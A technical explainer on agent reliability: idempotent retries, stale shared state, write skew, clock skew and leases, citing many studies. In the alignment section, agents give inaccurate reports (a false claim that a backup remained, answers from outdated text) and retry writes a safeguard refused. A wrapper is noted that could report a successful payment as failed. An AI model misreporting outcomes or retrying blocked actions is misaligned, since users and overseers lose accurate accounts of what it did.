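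The algorithm that Mansoor and colleagues published returns a failure to the model if an action's outcome is still unknown when the retries run out. An agent could then tell its principal that a payment failed when it had gone through. With the single retry allowed in the experiments, the algorithm as printed would also report failure after a successful retry, because it ends before reading the second reply, though the code used in the tests may differ. A wrapper should return "unknown" as a separate result, so that the agent can escalate or at least report that the outcome is uncertain.

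The key is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a time bucket, which is the clock time rounded down to a fixed interval. The bucket presumably lets an agent deliberately repeat an action later. But if the harness recomputes the key for a retry that falls in a new bucket, the key changes and the service carries out both requests. With five-minute buckets, this would happen if a first attempt at 10:04:40 were retried at 10:05:10, because a new bucket starts at 10:05.

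If first attempts start at random times, a retry after *g* seconds falls into the next *B*-second bucket with probability *g*/*B*, for *g* smaller than *B*. With a 30-second delay and 300-second buckets, that is 30/300, or 10%. Longer buckets make this less likely, but they also make it more likely that Dana's two payments fall into the same bucket and share a key.

The published algorithm avoids the boundary problem within one wrapped call because it receives the key once and reuses it. The problem returns if the model calls the tool again after a reported failure, or if the harness restarts and recomputes the key.

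Mansoor and colleagues tested one model on both tasks at three fault levels. They ran each combination of task and fault level 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for 300 runs in all. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

| Task | Faults | Without wrapper | With wrapper | p |
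|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Two of the six results narrowly miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, although the reduction is described as significant in every setting in the paper's summary. Duplicates fell in all six, so the effect is probably real, but the experiment cannot show how much the keys contributed to it. The prompt for the agent without the wrapper also told it to omit keys, and no variant used keys alone.

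The wrapped agent completed the customer task in every run, but at the high fault level, a fifth of its runs contained a duplicate. The success rate alone would not show those duplicates.

### Repeating a request or asking for a new answer

Engineers use "retry" for two different operations. After a network fault, the harness should resend the same content with the same idempotency key to get the result of the original request. If the model gives a bad answer, such as a malformed tool call, the harness should generate a new sample to get a different one.

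Generating a new model reply and resending a saved request are different kinds of retry, and using either in place of the other causes problems. If a harness caches model replies under a hash of the prompt, retrying after a malformed reply returns the same malformed reply. If it responds to a network fault by generating a new sample, the model may write a different email or choose a different hotel while the original request is still running. The harness can safely generate new samples until it sends the action to the service. After that, it should resend only the saved request.

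If the agent has sent a wrong request, such as a charge for $400 instead of $40, the corrected request is a new action and needs a new idempotency key. Stripe tells clients to check, before sending it, that the original did not succeed and is not still running. If the original succeeded, the customer needs a refund.

MCP adds another kind of retry. A tool server can respond to a call by requesting missing information, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The added answers change the parameters, so a server that compares all of them with the original call's would reject the reused idempotency key. The server should leave the answers out of that comparison and request any missing information before it causes side effects.

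### Who should hold the key

An idempotency key protects only against retries made below the layer that created it. Stripe's client libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries, but if the model calls the payment tool again, the library treats this as a new call and may generate a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers to create and save the key themselves if their application retries across separate calls or restarts.

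For a single agent, the harness should hold the key, because a model may change it when retrying, as happened in Li's tests. If an orchestrator can replace a sub-agent that has stopped responding, it should create the key and give the replacement the same one.

MCP makes this harder because it has no standard field for an idempotency key. MarlzRana's draft code change, *wip* (2026), would have added one to a client library, but a maintainer closed it because the library cannot add fields before the specification does. The maintainer said the project had deferred idempotency keys to a later proposal, which nobody had filed by March 2026. MCP's November 2026 roadmap does not list them, although it allows for other work.

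The protocol's own request number cannot serve as a key. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that a client that loses the connection during a call must send it again under a new number. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, closing the connection also counts as cancelling the request, but the server only has to try to stop work as soon as practical, so the charge may already have gone through.

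For now, a tool server can accept a key as an ordinary argument, as Munjal recommends in conference slides on MCP tools. The model normally fills in a tool's arguments, so the harness should remove the key from the tool description the model receives and supply it when making the call.

### What the idempotent hint guarantees

A tool server can set a property called `idempotentHint` to tell clients that they can safely call a tool again with the same arguments. It defaults to false. In a post on these properties, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that they are hints, not contracts, and that clients must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. For example, a server can set the hint on a tool that charges a card every time it is called.

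Even an accurate hint covers only calls with identical arguments, so it does not make a reworded email safe to send again. It also does not supply a key or specify how long the server keeps one. If a payment tool takes a key as an argument and deletes it after 15 minutes, the hint is true only until then. A harness should allow automatic retries only if the server is trusted and someone has tested what happens when the same call arrives twice, including after a delay.

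### When a service accepts no key

Brooker (2014) knows of no good general way to make every side effect happen exactly once, and suspects that none exists. Some actions still allow a partial substitute.

If the agent can choose a new record's identifier, it can ask the service to create the record only if that identifier is unused. A second attempt with the same identifier then fails without creating a duplicate. If the service chooses the identifier, the agent can often put its own reference in a memo or description field. This doesn't prevent duplicates, but it lets the agent tell Monday's payment to Dana from Tuesday's when it reads the records back.

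A developer can also put a small server in front of the service and have it keep the record of keys. The server will stop repeats from the model and the harness, as long as it never resends a request whose outcome it doesn't know. It can't stop the network between it and the service from delivering a request twice. If it crashes after sending an email but before recording the result, it can't tell whether the email went out, so it should report the outcome as unknown and let a person decide whether to resend it.

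For some updates, the agent can set a final value instead of requesting an increase or decrease. Adding one item to an order of six is unsafe to repeat, but setting the quantity to seven is safe as long as nobody else edits the order. If a colleague changes the quantity to nine and a delayed copy of the agent's request then arrives, the order goes back to seven.

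## Keeping agents from acting on outdated shared state

An order can also go from nine items back to seven without a repeated request. Suppose an agent reads a quantity of six and plans for two minutes. During that time a colleague changes the quantity to nine, and the agent then sets it to seven. This overwrites the colleague's change, which engineers call a lost update. An idempotency key doesn't prevent it, because the agent's request runs exactly once. The agent acted on stale data, which was correct when the agent read it but had since changed.

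### What a service promises about a read

Large services keep several copies of their data on different machines, and a change takes time to reach them all. A consistency model specifies which writes a read must reflect, and in what order. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory shared between agents needs such rules and that nobody had yet defined them formally. The databases behind most tools do have consistency models, four of which are especially relevant to agents.

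Suppose that at 10:00 a user moves a trip from 14 June to 21 June and its hotel from Berlin to Cologne in one step. An agent reads both records at 10:01.

| Model | Guarantee | What the agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizable | A read reflects every write that finished before it began, as if there were only one copy | 21 June, Cologne |
| Snapshot | All reads in a transaction show the data at one moment | Both new values, or both old ones if the transaction began before 10:00 |
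| Read-your-writes | A client sees its own earlier writes | The new values if the agent made the change itself, but possibly old ones if the user did |
| Eventual | All copies agree some time after the writes stop | Any mixture, and a second read may return an older value than the first |

The read-your-writes guarantee usually applies to a session, which is one client's continuous exchange with a service. An agent that resumes after a crash or hands its work to a sub-agent may start a new session and lose the guarantee. The email service in Li's tests offered even less, since a search of the Sent folder could miss a message the agent had sent a minute earlier.

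The agent's builder can rarely change the consistency model of someone else's service, but some databases let the caller request a linearizable read. This usually takes longer because the database's copies of the data have to communicate first.

### Waiting or risking old data

When the copies cannot communicate, a system must give up either consistency (here, linearizability) or availability (every working server answers). Eric Brewer conjectured this in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. The result is known as CAP, for consistency, availability and partition tolerance (the system keeps its guarantees when the network splits).

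Suppose two servers store the trip date, and the link between them fails. The user then changes the date on the first server, and the agent queries the second. The second server can return the old date, 14 June, or wait to answer until the link is restored. The change cannot reach it while the link is down, so it cannot guarantee an answer that is both prompt and current.

Designers can't rule out network failures, so they have to choose between making an agent wait and risking old data, and the choice can differ for each action. An agent drafting an itinerary can work from an old copy, but one about to buy a non-refundable ticket should wait. When a tool answers from a copy that may be out of date, its reply should indicate that, because the value alone doesn't show this to the model.

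An agent has a similar problem even when the network works. The model receives no updates while it generates text, so either everything else that changes the shared state waits for it to finish, or the agent risks acting on outdated information.

### Why the gap is wider for agents

A typical database transaction takes milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's equivalent takes seconds to minutes, mostly because the model needs time to generate its output. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole code repository before editing one file.

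Conflicts become more likely when an agent takes longer between reading and writing, and when its plan depends on more records. Suppose other people change a given record once an hour on average, at random times. A program that writes 10 milliseconds after reading would encounter a change about once in 360,000 attempts. An agent that takes two minutes would encounter one about 3% of the time. If its plan depends on 50 such records, the chance that at least one has changed is about 81%.

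Many of those changes will not affect the plan, but the agent has no way to notice the ones that do. The harness normally adds each tool result to the context and does not update it afterward. In a multiprocessor, hardware marks a processor's local copy of data as invalid when another processor changes the original, but most agent harnesses have no such mechanism for tool results.

### The stale-generation anomaly

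Khan (2026) names and defines the resulting failure in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th.

Khan divides an operation into reading, generating and writing. Let *i* and *j* be operations by different agents, and let *c* be a record that *i* reads and *j* writes. Operation *i* shows stale generation if

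read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*,

and the value that *i* read from *c* differs from the value that *j* wrote. The first condition places the other agent's write inside the gap, and the second excludes writes that changed nothing.

A snapshot alone does not prevent this. The booking agent's read was accurate when it was made, and every other value it read may have come from the same moment. When the agent writes, the system must also check that the values the agent read still hold. Khan confirmed this with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a small system. It found a case with only two agents and one record. Khan also wrote a detector for recorded runs, with a computer-checked proof that it reports exactly the cases that meet the definition.

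The table shows how often the anomaly occurred when agents running on GPT-4o did three kinds of work, with 100 sessions for each combination.

| Workload | No protection | Locks | Snapshot isolation with a check at the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer share a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

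Khan designed the first workload to produce the anomaly and the second to avoid it, so these rates are weak evidence of how common it is. The remaining 3% of sessions are more informative. In them, the triager read the ticket and passed on its decision without writing to the shared store, so the check on writes never ran. Agents often influence each other through messages alone, and a safeguard that covers only writes will miss that influence.

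Two further tests suggest that the anomaly depends on how a system shares its data. Across six scenarios modelled on public templates, it occurred in 90 of 600 sessions, all in the one scenario with a shared workspace. It occurred in none of 600 recorded runs from existing agent frameworks, few of which had agents that read shared records before other agents changed them.

A case that meets the definition may also be harmless. Khan reran some of the agents with the current value in place of the old one. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The decision of the editor, which wrote text that did not depend on the old value, changed in none of 100. Stopping the editor whenever its value was outdated would have wasted its work.

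### Outdated facts in the context

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested what agents do with an outdated value still in their context. In their example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of $100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50, but the agent tells a customer that a $60 order does not qualify.

The benchmark has 40 questions that an agent answers by reading files. The files at first contain a false fact, which the test software replaces with the true one as soon as the agent has read it, so an agent that rereads the file will find the right answer. When the files contained no false facts, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The table shows how many they got right when the files changed.

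| What the harness does after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Adds a notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Makes the agent view the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrects the old text in the context, or removes it and requires a new read | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when the agent acted on it. In the GLM runs, agents that reread a file after the notice were right in 17 of 18 cases. Of the eight that saw the notice during their work and did not reread the file, two were right. Correcting the context used 41% to 53% fewer tokens than showing the change, because the agents needed fewer steps.

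The perfect score comes from a small test in which every edit went through a tool the harness could monitor. The harness would not have detected an edit by another program. The method also does not correct any summary, plan or decision the agent has already based on the old fact.

### A current fact and an outdated plan

When one agent makes a plan and another carries it out, the plan can be outdated by the time it is used. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, but a second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest customer requirement and ships the order anyway. Both records are the newest versions, but the plan is based on a requirement that no longer exists.

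Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows with no safeguard. Only three of the executing agents held an old copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement in its memory and still took the wrong action, though it could have noticed the contradiction by comparing that requirement with the plan.

One remedy is to store, with each plan, the versions of the records that the planner used. Before an important action, the harness checks with each record's owner that the stored version is still current. If it is not, the agent may replan once, and a second mismatch blocks the action. In 30 test workflows, each with one change inserted after planning, this method always led to the right outcome, while refreshing the agent's memory without checking the plan always failed.

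That comparison makes the remedy look a little better than it should, because the memory refresh came only after the agent had chosen its action. When Chen and colleagues refreshed the memory earlier, the agent adapted its action in 28 of 30 runs. None of those runs succeeded either. A later agent still had the old requirement and reversed the correct action, so every agent that can change the result needs the current inputs.

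The check added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action over a simulated mobile network, however often the records changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Announcing changes was faster than the check, or about as fast, up to roughly one change per action. The check depends on the application to record the right inputs and cannot detect a change to a record that wasn't listed as an input.

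### Two correct deletions that leave no backup

Checking the version of the record an agent is about to change will not catch every conflict. Suppose a company has two backups, A and B, and allows an agent to delete one if another copy exists.

| Time | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Backups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Lists the backups and finds A and B | | A, B |
| 5 s | | Lists the backups and finds A and B | A, B |
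| 40 s | Deletes A, because B exists | | B |
| 45 s | | Deletes B, because A existed at 5 s | None |

Each agent followed the rule based on the information it had. This failure is called write skew, which *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes as several transactions together breaking a constraint on the data they change, when none could have broken it alone.

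The two agents changed different records, and so many common safeguards let both deletions through.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Linearizable reads | Both backups go, since both lists were correct when the agents read them |
| Snapshot isolation | Both go, since it refuses a write only when two transactions change the same record |
| Version check on the backup being deleted | Both go, since nobody had changed B when Agent 2 deleted it |
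| Listing the backups again just before deleting | One survives here, but both go if the agents check at the same moment |
| Serializable transactions | The database refuses one deletion |
| Version check on the whole set of backups | The service refuses the second deletion |
| Lock on the set, held during the check and the deletion | Agent 2 waits, then finds only B and keeps it |

Serializable means that the result must match what the transactions would produce if they ran one at a time in some order. Whichever agent ran first, the second would have found only one backup and left it alone. *TOKI* (2026) makes the same distinction in its list of database anomalies, where snapshot isolation prevents a lost update but only serializability prevents write skew.

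Backups often sit in a storage service without serializable transactions. In that case, the developer can keep one small record for the whole set of backups, with a version number that goes up at every deletion. Suppose both agents read version 7. Agent 1 deletes backup A and raises the number to 8. The deletion tool then rejects Agent 2's request because it still lists version 7. This works only if all deletions go through that tool.

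Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a closely related race in the PostgreSQL database, in which one process deletes a file record while another adds a reference to it. Checking only the file record allowed the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. Making the delete command also search for references helped when the reference was already in place. But when the two processes overlapped, the deletion was again unsafe in all 100 trials, because the search could run on a snapshot from before the reference appeared. When both processes first locked the same record, no unsafe deletion occurred, and the typical deletion took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

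Lyu and colleagues recorded a case with the same structure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. One agent had to find and repair every service that ran a faulty software image, while another had to create a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the service's image before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the test copy used the faulty image and would have received customer traffic at the next release.

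### Shortening the time between check and use

Security engineers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". An attacker can exploit this gap by changing what was checked. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and judged by hand that 56 involved a check that a later change could invalidate.

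Researchers combined three defences against agents acting on state that has changed since they checked it. They rewrote the user's request to discourage separate checks, monitored for risky pairs of tool calls, and merged each such pair into a single call so that the model no longer had to generate output between the check and the action. Together, the defences reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

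The improvement from 12% to 8% of 66 runs is a difference of only about three runs, from eight to five. The true number of risky runs may also be much higher. The researchers checked by hand and found vulnerable plans in 55 of the 66 tasks, and rewriting the requests reduced that only to 53. The monitor detected 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans. Since 14% of 55 is about eight, the 12% figure may include only the runs that the monitor detected.

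The shorter gap between the check and the action is the more useful result because it makes an accidental conflict about 95% less likely. Merging the two into one call still leaves a small gap unless the service itself performs them as one step, and an attacker who can time a change can exploit that gap.

### Giving each record a single writer

Conflicting writes cannot occur if only one agent may change a given record. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams that worked this way, whose tasks were assigned in advance, with teams whose agents chose their own tasks and discussed them as they went. Each team had one to five agents running on the same model and had to complete 20 linked programming tasks.

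The self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had finished, and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. The median self-organised team was also slower than a single agent, working 0.88 times as fast, while the median preassigned team worked 1.36 times as fast.

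Preassignment can also leave a team waiting for its slowest member. In each round, the slowest agent took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than average in preassigned teams and 1.42 seconds longer in self-organised ones, where a faster agent could take over unfinished work. The experiment gave the preassigned teams a correct map of which tasks depended on which. A team that has to discover this as it works would probably gain less from preassignment.

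Without such an arrangement, agents may overwrite each other's work nearly every time. In *S-Bus* (2026), another paper by Khan, four agents wrote to one shared record, and work disappeared without an error in all 20 trials. But having a single writer protects only against conflicting writes. The two agents on the Kubernetes cluster never changed the same object, yet their stale reads still led to a faulty result.

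### What the safeguards cost

| Method | How it works | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Others wait from the agent's read until its write | Waiting, and deadlocks | Changes by anyone who ignores the lock |
| Version check | The service refuses a write if the record has changed since the agent read it | Repeated work after a refusal | Changes to records that the check leaves out |
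| Single writer | One agent makes all changes to a record | Delays when that agent is slow | Stale reads by the other agents |
| Rereading | The harness reads again just before the action | One more read per action | Changes after the second read |

A deadlock occurs when two agents each hold a lock that the other needs. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads with frequent conflicts. When agents held locks until they finished, trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and the team was only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. With version checks that made an agent start again after a conflict, the team used 1.83 times as many tokens and was slightly slower than agents working one after another. With no coordination, 13% of trials succeeded.

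Khan measured much lower overhead. A check at the write added about 8% to token use on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies' results probably differ because of how often agents conflict and how much work they lose when they do. In Khan's high-conflict tests, the extra tokens rose with the share of writes that the system refused, at roughly one repeated generation per refusal. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, a refusal threw away an agent's whole task. A developer can reduce the lost work by dividing a long task into short rounds of reading, deciding and writing.

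Version checks also refuse many writes that would have been safe. For example, if an agent is about to publish a validated dataset, a new entry in the dataset's audit log raises its version number, so the check blocks the write even though the entry doesn't affect the decision. Zheng and colleagues compared version checks with condition checks, which test only whether the facts behind the action still hold, on 16 infrastructure operations, introducing each change deliberately. Neither method allowed an unsafe write under the conditions it was set up for. The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases, and the condition check blocked none.

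A condition check, however, can catch only the hazards its list of conditions covers. When the researchers added five hazards that were not on the list, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three. It therefore makes sense to use condition checks where the requirements are well understood and version checks for the rest.

The harness should record the version number instead of relying on the model to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply it, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, mostly because weaker models wrote down a different number from the one they had seen. Sometimes that number matched the new version. There were no unsafe writes when they used the number the harness had recorded.

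Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent uses notices instead of locks and refusals, and ranks the agents at the start. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has read, the system sends the new value to the lower-priority agent, which decides which of its own actions need repair. Teams using CoAgent were 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, used 15% more tokens and succeeded almost as often. The notices in Liu, Fang and Qian's study did much worse, perhaps because they named the changed file without giving its new content. In 5% of trials, CoAgent's model still misjudged whether a change mattered. That may be acceptable for a setting that the system can restore, but CoAgent rightly delays payments and emails until every higher-priority agent has finished.

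For an irreversible action, the safest arrangement is to lock only the last step. The model decides without holding a lock, and then the tool takes the lock, rechecks the conditions, acts and releases the lock. Other agents then wait milliseconds instead of minutes. The lock needs an expiry time in case its holder crashes, and everyone who can change the data has to respect it.

### When acting on old data is an alignment problem

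Judged by the four questions, the lost backups are an ordinary bug with a severe result. Agent 2 had no authority to delete the last copy, because the company allowed deletion only while another copy existed, and nobody can undo the deletion. Agent 2 falsely reported that A remained, but it had no sign that A was gone. Most other models would have done the same with the same rule and the same list, so the deletion tool needs to change.

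An agent sometimes receives a notice that a file has changed but still answers from the old text. In other runs with the same notice, the agent rereads the file and answers correctly, so its choice to use the old text contributes to the false account it gives the user.

An agent may repeat a refused write because of how the refusal is worded. Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and recorded how often small open models tried again. When agents were told only that the version had changed, and could read only an outdated copy, they tried again in 48% of cases. When they could read the current data, the rate fell to 27%. It fell to 1.6% when the message also named the failed condition and its current value. Reviewers should therefore read the error message before drawing conclusions about the model's dispositions.

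The reviewer also needs to know what the agent had seen. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, give the example of a purchasing agent that completes an order after someone has withdrawn the approval. A log confirming that the shared record was correct does not show that the agent received the update. They took 398 pairs of runs in which one agent had met its duty and the other had not, and removed one piece of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had arrived. In 328 pairs, the two records became identical. The harness should log which version of each record reached the agent, when it arrived, and which of the agent's actions relied on it.

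## Handling clocks, deadlines and elapsed time

A log of when each update reached an agent depends on clocks, and the clocks of two machines rarely agree exactly. Engineers call the difference clock skew. Computers correct their clocks over the network, but each clock runs at a slightly different rate and drifts between corrections. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on intrusion detection, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Synchronisation still fails, although it has probably improved since then.

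Clock skew affects agents much as it affects other software. A server with a fast clock may reject an access token that is still valid, or treat a one-time approval as expired. A nightly job may start before the day's last records have arrived. Kleppmann (2016) points out in *How to do distributed locking* that clocks can also jump forwards or backwards when software or an administrator corrects them. A harness should therefore measure durations with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward, rather than by subtracting one time of day from another.

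### Why timestamps do not settle the order of events

In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a language model pipeline across several machines and shifted the timestamps of one stage. With shifts of up to 3 milliseconds, the logs stayed consistent. By 5 milliseconds, the logs showed messages arriving before they were sent, although the pipeline's speed and output were normal. In early trials, the machines' own clocks were sometimes more than 600 milliseconds off, even with automatic synchronisation running.

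Timestamps give the right order only when the clock error is smaller than the gap between the events. An agent's steps are usually seconds apart, so a few milliseconds of clock error seldom matter. They can matter when a program approves an action automatically and the action runs immediately.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without physical clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of these conditions holds:

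1. Both took place in the same process, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, which means that neither could have influenced the other.

A logical clock is a counter whose values follow this order. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. The recipient raises its own counter above the value in the message if it isn't already higher.

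Suppose a planning agent asks a reviewing agent to approve a payment, the reviewer approves it, and the planner tells a payment agent to pay. The reviewer's clock is ten seconds fast and the other two are correct.

| Event | Timestamp | Logical clock |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sends the request | 10:00:00 | 1 |
| Reviewer receives it | 10:00:11 | 2 |
| Reviewer sends its approval | 10:00:12 | 3 |
| Planner receives the approval | 10:00:03 | 4 |
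| Planner sends the instruction to pay | 10:00:04 | 5 |
| Payment agent receives it | 10:00:05 | 6 |
| Payment agent pays | 10:00:06 | 7 |

Sorted by timestamp, the log shows the payment six seconds before the approval. The logical clock puts them in the right order.

However, a lower number does not prove that an event came first. An unrelated refund from the payment agent could have the number 1 whether the agent issued it that morning or a second before the payment instruction arrived. A vector clock fixes this by keeping one counter per agent. One vector is lower than another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. According to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), one event's vector is lower than another's exactly when the first event happened before the second. With the counters in the order planner, reviewer, payment agent, the approval has the vector (1, 2, 0) and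 the refund has (0, 0, 1). Each vector has a counter that is higher than the matching one in the other, so neither vector is lower and the two events are concurrent.

Logical clocks account only for messages that pass through the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The second request may get the lower timestamp, because the system has no record of the call. The same problem arises when a manager approves a payment by phone. Lamport's first remedy is to add the missing information to the system. The caller tells the friend the first request's timestamp, and the friend asks for a later one. An agent system could do something similar by issuing a reference number for the manager's approval and requiring the payment to include it.

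Audit logs need the same kind of link. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes treating each timestamp as an interval that includes the possible clock error. If every clock above may be ten seconds off, the approval took place between 10:00:02 and 10:00:22 and the payment between 9:59:56 and 10:00:16. These intervals overlap, so the timestamps can't establish which came first, and a reviewer must take the order from a recorded dependency. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends a gateway that numbers events and links each one to an earlier event by hash. A hash published on a blockchain is weaker evidence of order because it shows only that a record existed by a certain time.

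### A model reads text, not a clock

Even with better clocks, a model cannot tell how much time has passed between messages unless the harness adds the time or the model looks it up. If a user asks how many seats are left on a flight and asks again an hour later, the new question directly follows the old answer in the model's context. Without the time, the model cannot distinguish the hour-old seat count from a current one.

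*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether timestamps help agents decide when to call a tool again. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations covering 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations, and gave each a short, medium and long gap before the last question. People judged whether the agent should repeat the tool call or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing would score 50%.

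Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected when the three versions of a conversation look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not a new call was needed. They also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests they judged the age of information partly by the number of messages.

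A general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the other models, while extra training on such decisions produced large gains in small open models. The score also weights both kinds of mistake equally, even though looking up a regulation twice wastes a few seconds and selling a seat that is no longer available can make someone miss a trip.

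Those models are now old. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied five newer ones, using 940 responses to synthetic conversations in Chinese. In one conversation, a user books a health check for 6 May, returns on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening. The agent has a clock tool, but the record doesn't show whether the user went to the appointment.

After the appointment date, the four models that show their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 cases. But in 42 of the 92 scorable responses that followed a clock check, they still treated the appointment as upcoming. The results varied greatly by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 responses, and its successor V4.1-Flash in none of 21. Across three of the test conditions, the models noted in their reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare for the appointment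 in 116 of 346 cases.

Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of such answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. A note stating that the date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The harness can compute that note with ordinary code. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) consider code more reliable than a model for simple expiry and deadline checks. The note should also state that the outcome is unknown, because 54% of the answers that followed it in Su and colleagues' tests used wording associated with a completed event, though some of that wording may have been hedged.

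### How well agents estimate and control their own runtime

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and exam questions. They asked each agent to work on a task for a set time, using three different durations per task. In separate runs without a time limit, they compared the agent's forecast of how long the task would take with the actual time. For 23 tasks, they also asked the agent afterwards how long the work had taken.

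The errors in the table are typical factors, so 2× means an answer twice or half the true value.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Error in keeping to the requested time | 1.2× | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| Error in forecasting the runtime | 2.9× | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| Error in estimating it afterwards, without time cues | About 2.6× | 5.4× | About 2.6× |

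Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Swapping Fable's and Astra's harnesses changed little, so the difference comes mainly from the models. All three agents tended to overestimate how long tasks would take, while people usually underestimate it.

When Sol estimated elapsed time afterwards from a transcript that still contained timestamps and tool durations, its typical error was only 1.07×. A tool that reported elapsed time made all the estimates almost exact. Without these cues, most of Sol's and Astra's large errors came from short exam questions. A harness that strips timestamps from tool output to save space therefore removes the agent's best evidence of how long it has been working.

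Agents under a deadline also do better when they can see how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that telling models the remaining time often improved their results in negotiations with time limits. Repeating the original deadline did not reliably help, presumably because the model then has to work out how much time has passed.

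### A lock that expires while the agent is thinking

A lease is a lock that expires after a set time, and an agent is likely to still be working when its lease expires. Suppose Agent A takes a 60-second lease on a shop's price list and then reasons for 90 seconds. Another agent could take the lease before A sends its update. To prevent conflicts, each new holder receives a fencing token, a number higher than the previous holder's, and includes it in every request. The shop's system can then reject any request with a lower number than one it has already seen.

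| Time | Event | Service that ignores tokens | Service that checks tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A takes the lease with token 7 and reads the list | Returns the list | Returns the list and records 7 |
| 60 s | The lease expires while A's model is still generating | | |
| 65 s | B takes the lease with token 8 and reads the list | Returns the list | Returns the list and records 8 |
| 80 s | B writes new prices | Accepts them | Accepts them |
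| 90 s | A writes its prices with token 7 | Accepts them, and B's prices are lost | Refuses them, because 7 is lower than 8 |

Kleppmann explains that Agent A can't rely on checking the lease just before writing, because the program may pause between the check and the write, or the network may delay the request. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. The token works regardless of the delay and doesn't depend on any clock.

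The service should record the token when B reads, as in the table, not only when B writes. Otherwise, the service could accept a late write from A that arrives between B's read and B's write, and B would overwrite it without having seen it.

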